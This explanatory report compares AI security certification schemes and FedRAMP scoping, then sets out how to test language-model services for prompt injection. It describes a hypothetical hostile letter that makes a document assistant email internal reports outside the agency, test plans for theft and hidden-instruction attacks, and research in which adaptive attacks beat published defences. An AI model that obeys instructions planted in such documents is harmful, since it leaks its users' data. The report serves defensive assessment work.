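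The certification scheme STAR for AI centers on a questionnaire of 320 questions. At Level 1, the provider completes the questionnaire itself and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes it in a registry. The provider can also submit it for automated grading. Level 2 adds a third-party assessment. The CSA's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four routes to Level 2: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, the two together, or SOC 2. Each route also requires a questionnaire that has passed the automated grading.

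The choice of routes makes Level 2 harder to interpret. *CSA STAR for AI*, an earlier description by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Level 2, so every Level 2 provider had at least shown an auditor how it managed AI. Now a provider may instead qualify through SOC 2, which has the weaknesses described above. The CSA calls the matrix the basis of every STAR for AI assessment, but a buyer should still ask whether the auditor examined the provider's answer on AIS-15 or the provider merely gave it. The CSA defines both levels by questionnaires and audits, and doesn't require a test attack on the service for listing.

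It is also hard to judge how widely providers have adopted the scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance advertises "over 3,400 assessments globally", but this figure covers the whole STAR programme, which began with cloud services, and doesn't include a separate count of the AI services in the registry.

The CSA has also compared the matrix with other frameworks, which gives a rough idea of how much they overlap. Bregkou reports that Germany's AIC4 fully covers 210 of the 247 objectives, ISO/IEC 42001 covers 145, and AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents, covers 70. AIUC-1 does not cover 104 objectives at all, but 97 of these concern matters such as physical security and staffing, which it deliberately leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. A scheme can therefore score low because it concentrates on AI, or high mainly because it covers data centres well.

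STAR for AI and the matrix are both voluntary. Level 2 depends on the underlying certificate or report, so it is only as recent as that audit.

### HITRUST's fixed requirements

HITRUST is a US certification body that began in health care. It introduced an AI security certification in late 2024, and its method differs sharply from SOC 2's. HITRUST writes the requirements, up to 44 of them depending on the system, and the provider can't replace them with weaker ones. An outside assessor checks the evidence, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before deciding whether to issue the certificate. The AI certification builds on HITRUST's ordinary security certifications, so a provider can't obtain it without one of those.

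HITRUST's requirements include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, verifying the origin and integrity of AI components, and limiting what a generative model can access. HITRUST also requires security testing that covers AI-specific threats. Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is one accepted form. The provider must test before deploying a new model and at least once a year afterwards.

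Company C from the SOC 2 example couldn't leave model security out of its HITRUST assessment, and its assessor wouldn't need to argue that testing was a good idea. HITRUST requires a provider to run the tests and deal with the results, but it doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a standard set of attacks. A provider that tested lightly and one that tested thoroughly might both satisfy the requirement, so buyers still need to see the test report.

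The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which ordinary certification it accompanies. Providers are not legally obliged to seek it, but those that do must meet its requirements.

### Germany's C5 and AIC4

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes two catalogues of criteria, C5 for cloud services in general and AIC4 for cloud services that use machine learning. Auditors report on both in much the same form as SOC 2, and C5 reports also come in Type 1 and Type 2. The BSI's criteria are considerably more detailed than those of SOC 2.

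The BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* classifies the catalogue as non-binding. However, German law has required a C5 Type 2 report in the healthcare sector since 1 July 2025, according to the audit and advisory firm Rödl & Partner (2025). heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* notes that many other service providers also treat the BSI's requirements as a legal precondition.

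The 2026 edition replaces the one from 2020. Rödl & Partner described its draft as extending the catalogue's focus to AI, the supply chain and technical security. According to KPMG's *minimum requirements for security of cloud services*, the new edition becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, and providers may adopt it earlier. Until then, a customer could receive a valid C5 report based on the 2020 edition, which predates ChatGPT and names none of the four risks. A customer buying a language model service therefore has good reason to ask which edition the auditor used.

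According to the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, C5 sets minimum requirements for every cloud service, and AIC4, which dates from 2021, adds criteria for those that use machine learning. These cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, from development to operation.

Unlike C5, AIC4 makes the provider test the model itself. Its robustness criteria were a response to attacks on the machine learning of the time, such as small changes to an image that make a classifier mistake one object for another. Security researchers only began using the term "prompt injection" in 2022. An auditor could reasonably treat a malicious instruction in a document as another kind of manipulated input and expect the provider to test for it. But a provider could equally present robustness tests designed for classifiers, and it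 isn't clear from the catalogue's wording whether those would be enough.

AIC4 has not been overhauled as C5 was in 2026, although the CSA still included it in its comparison of frameworks that July. It is also optional in Germany. Under the healthcare rule, a hospital that puts patient data into a cloud-based assistant must obtain a C5 report from the provider, but not an AIC4 report. The hospital can therefore comply with the law without receiving any evidence about how the assistant responds to hostile text.

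### Australia's Information Security Manual and IRAP

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, stopped certifying cloud services in March 2020. That July it retired its list of certified services, which voided the existing certifications. The Directorate still endorses individual assessors through the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). They examine a service against the Information Security Manual and report their findings.

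IRAP assessors don't pass or fail systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) warns that a completed assessment doesn't imply that a system is compliant, approved or "secure". IRAP doesn't certify products, so a provider that advertises its product as "IRAP certified" is making a false claim.

The assessment is compulsory for government use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020), updated in June 2026, cites the government's protective security policy, under which an endorsed assessor must examine any cloud service up to the SECRET level. The Directorate's own assessors or their delegates assess TOP SECRET services. The controls in the manual are less binding, and the Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) describes each new one as a recommendation. If a provider hasn't implemented a control, the assessor reports the gap and the agency decides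 whether it can accept the risk.

Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for procurement and outsourcing* (2026), whether an AI product counts as a cloud service depends on how it is deployed and who manages it, not on whether the model is closed or openly available. An agency that runs an open model on its own servers may therefore need a different kind of assessment from one that buys the same model as an online service.

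The manual's controls come closer to covering the four risks than those of the other schemes. The numbers below are from the September 2026 edition.

| Risk | Control | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | ISM-1924 | Evaluate users' prompts to detect and mitigate adversarial inputs |
| Prompt injection | ISM-2158 | Treat external content that an agent retrieves as untrusted throughout |
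| Output exfiltration | ISM-2094 | Filter content to detect and block exposure of sensitive data |
| Output exfiltration | ISM-2112 | Disable direct access to external public data sources in applications that process classified data |
| Jailbreak | ISM-1924 | Detect prompts designed to help produce sensitive or harmful content |
| Model provenance | ISM-2086 | Verify the source and integrity of models and weights |
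| Model provenance | ISM-2087 | Verify the source and integrity of training data |

The manual doesn't use the word "jailbreak", but ISM-1924 clearly covers jailbreaking. Until September 2025, the control was much narrower. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) had recommended checking the "sentence perplexity" of prompts, a measure of how improbable a text is. This can catch attacks that append gibberish to a request, but it can miss a jailbreak in ordinary English, which looks quite probable. The current wording lets the provider choose a better method.

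In June 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) added a control, ISM-1923, which recommended that developers mitigate everything on the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications. This list of common weaknesses comes from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025) withdrew ISM-1923 and introduced specific controls, including the ones on outputs and provenance above. The current manual mentions the OWASP list only as further reading, so an assessor can no longer cite it as a control.

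A control that points to an outside list stays current without government effort. But a provider could claim to have "mitigated" prompt injection after adding almost any filter, and the assessor would have little basis to disagree. The specific controls give the provider and the assessor something more definite to examine.

ISM-2158, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), is the most ambitious of these controls. It applies to agents and requires the application to treat retrieved content as untrusted even after checking and cleaning it. The application must also prevent that content from overriding system instructions, access controls, tool permissions or human approval requirements.

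The assessor can verify parts of this with conventional methods. Ordinary software can enforce tool permissions and approval steps outside the model, where text in an email can't change them. But the model reads its system instructions in the same context as the email, so the email may affect whether it follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that cleaning and delimiting content can't eliminate indirect prompt injection. An installed filter is therefore not enough evidence for an assessor to mark ISM-2158 as fully effective.

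A related control, ISM-2157, limits the damage when the model follows the wrong instruction. A tool may do only what both the user's access rights and the agent's current task allow. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an employee's email shouldn't be able to send messages, even if the employee can, because the task doesn't require it. A hostile email could then corrupt the summary but couldn't make the assistant forward the mailbox. FedRAMP's indicator on least privilege doesn't clearly require limiting tools to the current task.

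If the task is to answer the email, the assistant does need to send messages. For such cases, ISM-2113 also calls for human approval before sensitive or high-impact actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) specify that the person should see the proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the likely consequences. This would help a careful employee catch a reply addressed to a stranger, but it would help less if the employee had already reviewed dozens of requests that day.

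Other new controls make an investigation easier. ISM-2159 calls for central logs of an agent's tool use, external requests and outputs, whereas FedRAMP lets the provider decide what to log. ISM-2133 calls for each agent to have its own identity, and ISM-2135 calls for a register of the tools, permissions and data each one can access. An assessor could use that register to identify which agents need the closest attention.

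The manual is weaker on testing. ISM-2118 calls for vulnerability assessments and penetration tests before deployment, before significant changes and at least every six months, an interval shortened from a year in September 2026. But the control applies to systems in general, so a tester could spend the entire exercise on the network and the login page without testing the model. ISM-2114 calls for monitoring an AI application against a baseline of expected behaviour, which may reveal a change but doesn't show how well the application resists attack.

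The rules also don't ensure that the assessor knows how to test a model. To endorse an assessor, the Australian Signals Directorate requires at least five years of relevant security experience, two recognised qualifications, a training course and an exam with a pass mark of 80%. None of the qualifications it lists is specific to AI, so endorsement doesn't show that an assessor has this expertise, though they may well have it.

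Assessments must take place at least every 24 months, and the Australian Signals Directorate requires assessors to use the latest edition of the manual available before they begin, or a later one. Because the AI controls change several times a year, it can be a long time before a provider is assessed against new ones. An assessor who started work in August 2026 could have used the June edition, which lacked all four of the new controls on agents' tools, permissions, retrieved content and logs. The provider might then not be assessed against those controls until August 2028. Agencies should check which edition the assessor used as well as the date of the report.

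### The schemes compared

In the table, a risk counts as named only if the scheme's own controls or criteria address it, regardless of what a provider chooses to add.

| Scheme | What the result covers | Who checks | Are any of the four risks named? | Must anyone test the model's behaviour? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | Certification body | No | No | Three years, with yearly audits |
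| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Certification body | Origin of data only | Yes, but the company sets the criteria and needn't include attacks | Three years, with yearly audits |
| SOC 2 | The provider's described system and controls | Accounting firm | No | Only if the provider's controls include it | Describes a past date or period |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The provider's answers about its AI service | The provider itself | Prompt injection and provenance | Not a condition of listing | Reflects the date of the answers |
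| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The same answers plus an ISO or SOC 2 audit | Outside auditor | Prompt injection and provenance | Not a condition of listing | Follows the underlying audit |
| HITRUST AI security certification | An AI system, on top of an ordinary HITRUST certification | Outside assessor, then HITRUST | Provenance, with filtering of inputs and outputs | Yes, including AI-specific threats | One or two years |
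| C5, 2020 edition | A cloud service | Independent auditor | No | No | Describes a past date or period |
| AIC4 | A cloud service that uses machine learning | Independent auditor | Robustness in general terms | Yes, for robustness | Describes a past date or period |
| IRAP | A service measured against the Australian manual | Endorsed assessor | All four, though not "jailbreak" by name | Not specifically; system penetration tests every six months | Up to 24 months |

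## Deciding what falls inside the assessment

The assessment scope is the set of components and data flows that the certification covers. The assessor may never look at the log of employees' prompts if it lies outside the scope. The provider draws up the scope, so a buyer needs to know what rules the provider had to follow.

### FedRAMP's Minimum Assessment Scope

An agency first decides whether FedRAMP applies to its planned use, which depends mainly on how sensitive the information is. FedRAMP treats a public chatbot that employees use only with public information much like a search engine, and excludes it. It covers a shared cloud service that indexes an agency's internal documents and email. It can also cover a coding assistant when it is used with private code but exclude the same assistant when it is used with public code.

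If the use is in scope, the provider has to work out which parts of its service the assessment will cover. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Services already certified when the rule came out have until their first independent assessment after 1 January 2027 to adopt it, so some current certificates still reflect an older boundary.

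FedRAMP defines "handle" as any action taken with information, so a component that only passes a prompt along still handles it. Its definition of information resources includes employees and procedures as well as machines. Customer data is whatever the agency and its users upload, store or otherwise supply, which clearly includes the text of a prompt but normally not the provider's own record of when someone sent a request.

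The definition is less clear about a model's answers, because the agency didn't supply them. A provider could argue that they aren't customer data, but that argument is weak when an answer summarizes the agency's own files, because the summary discloses what the files contain.

For each third-party resource that meets the test, the provider must document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, how it reduces the potential impact on customer data, and which compensating controls it has. A compensating control is a substitute for a safeguard that the provider can't apply directly.

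FedRAMP's 2025 draft was stricter about uncertified suppliers than the current rule, which doesn't distinguish them from certified ones. According to National Law Review's *FedRAMP 20x* (2025), the draft would have limited the assessment of a certified supplier to how the provider configured and used it. For an uncertified supplier, the assessment would have covered everything that handled or was likely to affect federal information. Under the current rule, an assessor could still insist on examining an uncertified model company's servers, since they handle customer data. But FedRAMP defines a third-party resource as one "not entirely included" in the scope, so the provider has grounds to describe the supplier instead of opening it to assessment.

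### A document assistant

Suppose a small company, the provider, sells federal agencies an assistant that answers questions about their documents. It rents servers and storage from a large, certified cloud host. It has no model of its own, so its application sends text to another company's model through an interface, an address where software can submit requests and receive responses. The assistant also has a store of searchable files, a tool for sending email and a log of prompts and answers.

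An employee who oversees contractors asks the assistant to summarise recent complaints about a cleaning firm and email the summary to a manager. The request goes through six steps:

1. The application confirms the employee's identity through the agency's single sign-on.
2. It searches the file store and retrieves three passages that the employee is allowed to read. Two come from internal reports, and the third comes from a letter that a member of the public submitted.
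3. It combines the system instructions, the request and the passages into one context and sends this to the model company over an encrypted connection.
4. The model company runs the model and returns a summary, along with a request to use the email tool. It may also keep a copy of the exchange to check for abuse.
5. The application checks that the employee may send email, and the tool sends the summary through the agency's mail server.
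6. The application displays the summary and writes the prompt, the passages and the answer to the log.

The application, file store, model, email tool and log all handle customer data, so they meet FedRAMP's test. The provider's employees who can read the log also meet it.

For the model, the provider would record which interface it calls and explain that it can't build a comparable model itself. To reduce the impact of a breach, it might send only the relevant passages of each file. As a compensating control, it might keep its own record of everything it sends, so that it could tell the agency what a breach had exposed.

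The provider inherits some controls from the host, such as the locks on the data centre's doors. The host operates these safeguards, and the provider relies on the host's certificate as evidence. Other controls are shared. For example, the host may offer encryption that the provider has to switch on. The last column of the table shows the agency's own duties.

| Component | Who runs it | Whose certificate covers it | What the agency must still secure |
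|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The provider, on the host's servers | The provider's for the software, the host's for the servers | User accounts and sign-on |
| File store | The provider, on the host's storage | The provider's for settings and access, the host's for the storage service | Which files go in and who may read each one |
| Model | The model company | The model company's, if it has one that covers this model and interface | Which data employees may submit and how they check the answers |
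| Email tool | The provider, through the agency's mail server | The provider's for the tool; the agency authorizes its own mail server | Permitted senders and recipients, and any approval step |
| Prompt log | The provider, on the host's storage | The provider's, and the host's for storage; the model company's for any copy it keeps | Who in the agency may read the log and how long to keep it |

### Where the large providers draw the line

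*Prompt injection security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is unusually direct about who is responsible for what in Bedrock, a service that lets customers use models from many companies. AWS secures the infrastructure and Bedrock itself, but the responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". The document compares this to AWS's database services, where AWS secures the database engine and customers prevent SQL injection in their own code. It recommends checking user input, limiting privileges and testing regularly for prompt injection, and AWS offers an optional filter called Guardrails.

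The division is reasonable in one respect, because AWS can't know which files and tools a customer will connect to a model. But AWS makes the comparison with SQL injection that David C considers dangerous.

The "customer" here is whoever builds on Bedrock. If the document assistant used Bedrock, the customer would be the small company, not the agency. The company's own terms might then make the agency responsible for the contents of the agency's files. If a letter in those files contained hostile instructions, each party could cite a document that made somebody else responsible.

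Google Cloud divides the work in much the same way for its AI platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, while customers secure their applications, test them regularly for vulnerabilities and monitor them for incidents.

Microsoft divides an AI service into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and needs a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer needs a second safety system, which inspects the material added to a prompt and the exchanges with plugins and data connectors. The usage layer covers accounts, devices, data governance and staff training. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it, so a customer that builds an application on Microsoft's platform gets a built-in filter for the model but has to protect its own application.

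Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application stack of a finished product such as Copilot, including plugins and safety systems. According to Microsoft's guide, the customer is still responsible for securing any data "provided or generated", which would include prompts and outputs. An agency buying the document assistant should ask its provider for an equally specific statement, particularly about text from outside the agency.

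### Hard cases

A certified host may offer models that its certificate doesn't cover. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists FedRAMP status model by model, separately for AWS's ordinary US regions and for GovCloud, its isolated regions for government work. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models received approval at the High level in GovCloud only in June 2026. Similarly, AWS lists Bedrock as in scope for Canada's government cloud programme but excludes Marketplace models that require a subscription. The document assistant's provider therefore has to check the exact model and region, and check again if it adds a model later. If it runs an openly available model on rented servers instead, the host's certificate covers only the servers, and the provider has to include the model in its own assessment.

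Two versions of one product can also have different coverage. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists FedRAMP coverage only for the government versions of ChatGPT and its developer interface. OpenAI requires requests to the government interface to go to a separate web address. A programmer who left the commercial address in the document assistant's settings would send agency files outside the certified service, and the employee might not notice. An assessor can easily catch this by checking the address in the settings and watching where the traffic goes. The government version of ChatGPT also searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, so an agency would learn little about its own version's web search from a test of the commercial one.

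Safety filters run by another company belong in the assessment, though a provider might see them as minor accessories. Suppose the document assistant's provider hires a specialist firm to scan every prompt and answer for attacks. The filter returns only "allow" or "block", but it reads everything the employee submits, which makes it one of the most sensitive components in the service. It also affects availability and integrity, because the provider has to decide what happens when the filter stops responding. If the application lets prompts through unfiltered, an attacker has a reason to overload the filter, and if it blocks them, the assistant stops working. An assessor can check which happens by disconnecting the filter.

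The assessment covers people as well as software, because hosts often scan prompts for signs of abuse and let employees read the ones their systems flag. Microsoft allows authorized employees to do this from secured workstations, with a manager's approval for each access, unless the customer has permission for modified monitoring. Google Cloud may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days under its standard terms, and it doesn't encrypt these logs with the customer's own keys. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. These terms matter to an agency because its legitimate work can look like abuse. If an investigator asks the document assistant to explain malware, the prompt may be flagged, and one of the host's employees may then read part of a confidential case file.

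The reviewers may also work for a different company from the host. In June 2026 anyone who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The security research firm Securosis quoted AWS's warning that this data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS's *Data retention* now marks that arrangement as legacy and describes another, in which AWS staff carry out any human review and the model's developer doesn't see the content. Google Cloud, however, still requires customers using these two models to share the data with Anthropic. Who might read an agency's prompt therefore depends on the host, the contract and the date, even for the same model.

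Fine-tuning on customer data adds components that are easy to overlook. If the provider trains a version of the model on the agency's old complaint files, those files and any temporary copies made for training are customer data. The new weights belong in scope too, because a model can repeat passages from its training data. Fine-tuning also weakens access permissions and deletion, two controls that worked for the file store. The store can hide a file from employees who lack permission to read it, but the model may reveal the file's contents to them. Deleting the original file doesn't remove its influence from the weights. OpenAI doesn't list fine-tuning among the functions of its government interface, so a provider using that interface might have to train the model elsewhere and find another certificate to cover the work.

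Agencies often add connectors themselves. An administrator might link the document assistant to the agency's calendar or to a system for tracking building repairs. The provider's certificate may cover the software that makes the link, but not the system at the other end. FedRAMP also excludes software that a provider delivers for an agency to install on its own machines, unless the provider fully manages it. Yet a connector can expose the model to new text from strangers, let it request new actions, or both. Before switching one on, the agency should reconsider its authorization to operate, because it accepted the risk of an assistant without that connection.

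### Narrow scopes

Suppose the letter about the cleaning firm contains hidden instructions for the assistant to add the two internal reports to its email and copy in an outside address. The provider included its application, file store, email tool and log in the assessment, and described the model as a third-party resource. The assessor confirmed that sign-on works, the files are encrypted and the email tool's password is safe. The model follows the hidden instructions anyway, and the reports leave the agency. The assessor's findings are still correct and the certificate is valid, but nobody checked how the model would respond to such a letter.

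The model company's certificate might not help either. AWS says its FedRAMP certification for Bedrock's serverless models (those that customers use without managing any servers) covers secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring. These protect the data passing through, but its description doesn't include how a model responds to hostile text.

Narrow scopes nevertheless have advantages. FedRAMP designed its rule to spare providers the review of components that don't affect security, and warned in an earlier draft that including services of negligible impact creates needless work for providers, assessors and agencies. Reusing assessments saves even more work. If hundreds of products run on the same certified host, one assessment of its data centres can serve them all. OpenAI similarly offers agencies a reusable package of evidence that includes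 its assessment scope and what it expects customers to secure. A narrow scope can also make duties clearer, because each company is responsible for the parts it can fix. A small provider can't fix a fault in the host's network, so making its assessor study that network would add cost without making anyone safer.

These arguments work best for components that behave much the same whatever the customer connects to them, such as encrypted storage, which protects a complaint letter as well as a payroll file. But a model's danger depends heavily on what it reads and which tools it can use, and the model company's assessor couldn't have examined a combination that the document assistant's provider put together later. That provider is the first company able to test the complete assistant, so the scope of its own assessment should include all the parts working together, even if the model company's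 servers stay outside.

An assessor can use FedRAMP's rule to press for this, because it requires the provider to document how information flows through every resource in its scope. For the document assistant, that documentation should show text from the public going into the file store, on to the model and out through the email tool. The assessor can then ask who has tested that path.

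## Testing for prompt injection

Standard methods for checking input don't work when an assessor tests whether a stranger's letter can affect how a model uses its email tool.

### Input validation and ordinary language

SI-10, the NIST control on input validation, works well for a database query. If the agency's complaints system had a search box for case numbers, which always have eight digits, the software could reject anything else. An assessor could enter a few database commands, confirm that the software rejects them, and mark the control as effective.

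A complaint letter can have any format or length and contain any characters. It will often include normal requests such as "Please send a copy of this to your manager." If a clerk reads the letter and decides to send a copy, nothing has gone wrong. But if the clerk asked an assistant only for a summary and the assistant sends the copy, an outsider has gained control of the assistant. The words are the same in both cases, so a check on the words alone can't identify the attack.

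The model has the same difficulty, because it receives the system instructions, the employee's request and the letter as a single sequence of tokens. A label such as "the following text is only data" just adds more tokens to that sequence. Training the model to prefer the designer's instructions creates only a tendency, which unfamiliar text can overcome.

SQL injection took a long time to bring under control, even with a proper fix available. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the technique was first described, and better defaults have since made them rare. A similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

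Validation is more useful when applied to the model's requests to its tools. A request to use the email tool, for example, has separate fields for the recipient, the subject and the message. Ordinary software can check the recipient against a list of permitted addresses, and nothing in the letter can change that list. An assessor applying SI-10 to a language model service will therefore learn more from the checks between the model and its tools than from the filter in front of the model.

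### Misusing the employee's permissions

Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no such fix exists for it.

The document assistant acts with the permissions of the employee using it. If instructions in a letter from the public cause the model to email two internal reports to an outside address, the application checks that the employee has signed in and is allowed to read the reports and send email. These checks pass because none of them tests whether the employee wanted to send the reports, and the log shows an ordinary email sent by an employee through the assistant.

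Least privilege, which is control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue, limits how much harm the attack can do. David C equates the worst case with giving the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools. The attacker may be able to reach every file the assistant can open, so restricting the assistant to the files on the cleaning contract protects the rest of the department's files. If the assistant had no email tool, the attacker could only corrupt the summary or smuggle data out through a link or image in the answer.

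These restrictions don't make the model less likely to follow the instructions in the letter. An assessor who confirms that permissions are narrow knows how large the loss could be, but still needs to attack the assistant to learn how likely it is.

### What FedRAMP requires of penetration testers

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. FedRAMP's guidance on these tests (2022) made six attack vectors, or routes of attack, mandatory. In the table, a "tenant" is one customer's instance of the service.

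| Attack vector | What the tester does | Could it reveal an indirect prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| External to corporate | Sends phishing emails to the provider's administrators | No, it tests people |
| External to target system | Attacks the service from the internet | Only if the tester treats submitted documents as a way in |
| Tenant to management system | Uses a customer's account to try to reach the provider's own systems | Possibly, since it includes "abuse of intended function" |
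| Tenant to tenant | Uses one customer's account to attack another customer | Possibly, if one customer's text can reach another's assistant |
| Mobile application | Attacks through the provider's mobile app | Unlikely |
| Client-side application or agents | Tests software that runs on the customer's machines | Unlikely, since "agents" here are ordinary installed programs |

FedRAMP's phishing test is close to what a language model service needs. The tester sends hostile messages and counts how many recipients do what the messages ask. FedRAMP wanted the provider's spam filters to let the emails through, so that the test would measure how people responded. A tester could measure an assistant in the same way, but FedRAMP's guidance came out five months before ChatGPT and doesn't mention language models.

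Assessors could add other attack vectors, and the official authorizing the service could ask for more testing. However, testers needed documented permission to attack another company's systems, so the document assistant's provider would have had to get it from the model company. FedRAMP also didn't require new tests of vectors that an underlying certified service had already addressed. A provider using a certified model could have argued that the model therefore needed no new tests, although nobody had tested it with the provider's own files and tools.

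FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to find vulnerabilities using "appropriate techniques", such as penetration testing and bug bounties, but does not list attack vectors. Its rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, a guide from a firm that advises providers, interprets the rules as letting providers define the scope and frequency of their tests. It advises anyone who remembers the old list of attack vectors to confirm what FedRAMP now expects.

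The new rules give an assessor a better argument for testing the model than any of the Key Security Indicators do. FedRAMP notes that its older guidance generally dealt only with "CVE-type vulnerabilities", meaning catalogued flaws in particular software. It now defines detection as all efforts to find weaknesses in a system. An assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's letter clearly has a weakness, so testing for it fits this definition.

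FedRAMP also distinguishes remediation, which eliminates a vulnerability, from mitigation, which reduces its risk. A provider that can't fully do either should keep making partial improvements. This suits prompt injection because a provider can record it as a known vulnerability and show the steps taken to address it without claiming to have eliminated it. But the rules don't name prompt injection, so a provider could still leave it out of its tests.

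OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list of weaknesses in language model applications, and its advice includes regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. Its separate AI Testing Guide has a test for indirect injection. Neither document binds a provider unless a scheme or a contract adopts it.

### A test for the document assistant

Before sending any attacks, the tester and the provider should agree on what an attacker might want and what would count as success. For the document assistant, the plan might include these four cases:

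| Attacker's goal | Where the hostile text enters | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Steal internal reports | A letter from the public | The email tool tries to send a report to the tester's outside address |
| Hide a complaint | A document from the cleaning firm | The summary leaves out a serious complaint that the tester planted |
| Trigger an unwanted action | An entry in a connected repairs system | The assistant uses a tool that the employee's request didn't call for |
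| Stop the work | Any file in the store | The assistant refuses to summarise complaints about the firm |

The tester should plant fake reports with distinctive phrases, so that a simple program can recognise them in an outgoing message. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated judges, such as another language model, can be unreliable because hostile text can fool them too. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

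The test should use the same model, instructions and tools that the agency will use. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance required tests between tenants to use the production service, because development copies are rarely identical to it. If the provider has a prompt filter, the tester should also test the model without it, to see how much protection the filter provides. FedRAMP now discourages providers from weakening a service to make testing easier, so it is better to run the unfiltered test on a separate copy.

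A model can respond differently to the same text, so the tester should repeat each attack. The tester should also revise the attacks after seeing which ones fail. Testers usually find weaknesses sooner if they know how the filter and the system instructions work. Some of the letters given to the assistant should be harmless, because otherwise an assistant that refuses to read any letter would get a perfect score.

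The exercise can also test the provider's monitoring. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that failed tool requests could reveal them early. If the tester causes 50 failed requests in an afternoon and nobody at the provider notices, that counts as a finding even if none of the attacks succeed.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

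At a rate of 1%, 10,000 hostile documents would lead to about 100 successful attacks. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tester can't tell from this test. If the rate were 0.1%, the tester would still get a clean result about 74% of the time, and 10,000 hostile documents would lead to about ten successful attacks.

| Independent attempts with no success | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Successes in 10,000 hostile documents at that rate |
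|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because attempts are rarely independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 letters tried ten times each, and each letter either nearly always worked or never did, the tester would have learned little more than by trying each letter once.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with coding tasks in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Overall, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but in nine scenarios none did. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the chance of all 200 failing in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion. Some scenarios must therefore be much easier to attack than others, so an average success rate can hide a task where most attacks succeed.

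The calculation also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. An attacker who finds one letter that works can send it 10,000 times and may succeed far more than 100 times. A fixed set of test attacks also increasingly understates the risk as developers train their models on it.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

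A program repeatedly proposed hostile texts, tried them against the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. In one version, a language model suggested the changes. In another, the program also trained the attacking model on its successes. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. The table gives the results of the automated search on defences against prompt injection.

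| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Above 90% for each |
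| PIGuard | Also uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool requests | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

A fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. An assessor who relied on that set would have approved all three.

On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that some policy required before the user's task could go ahead. A detector strict enough to catch such text would also block a lot of normal office correspondence.

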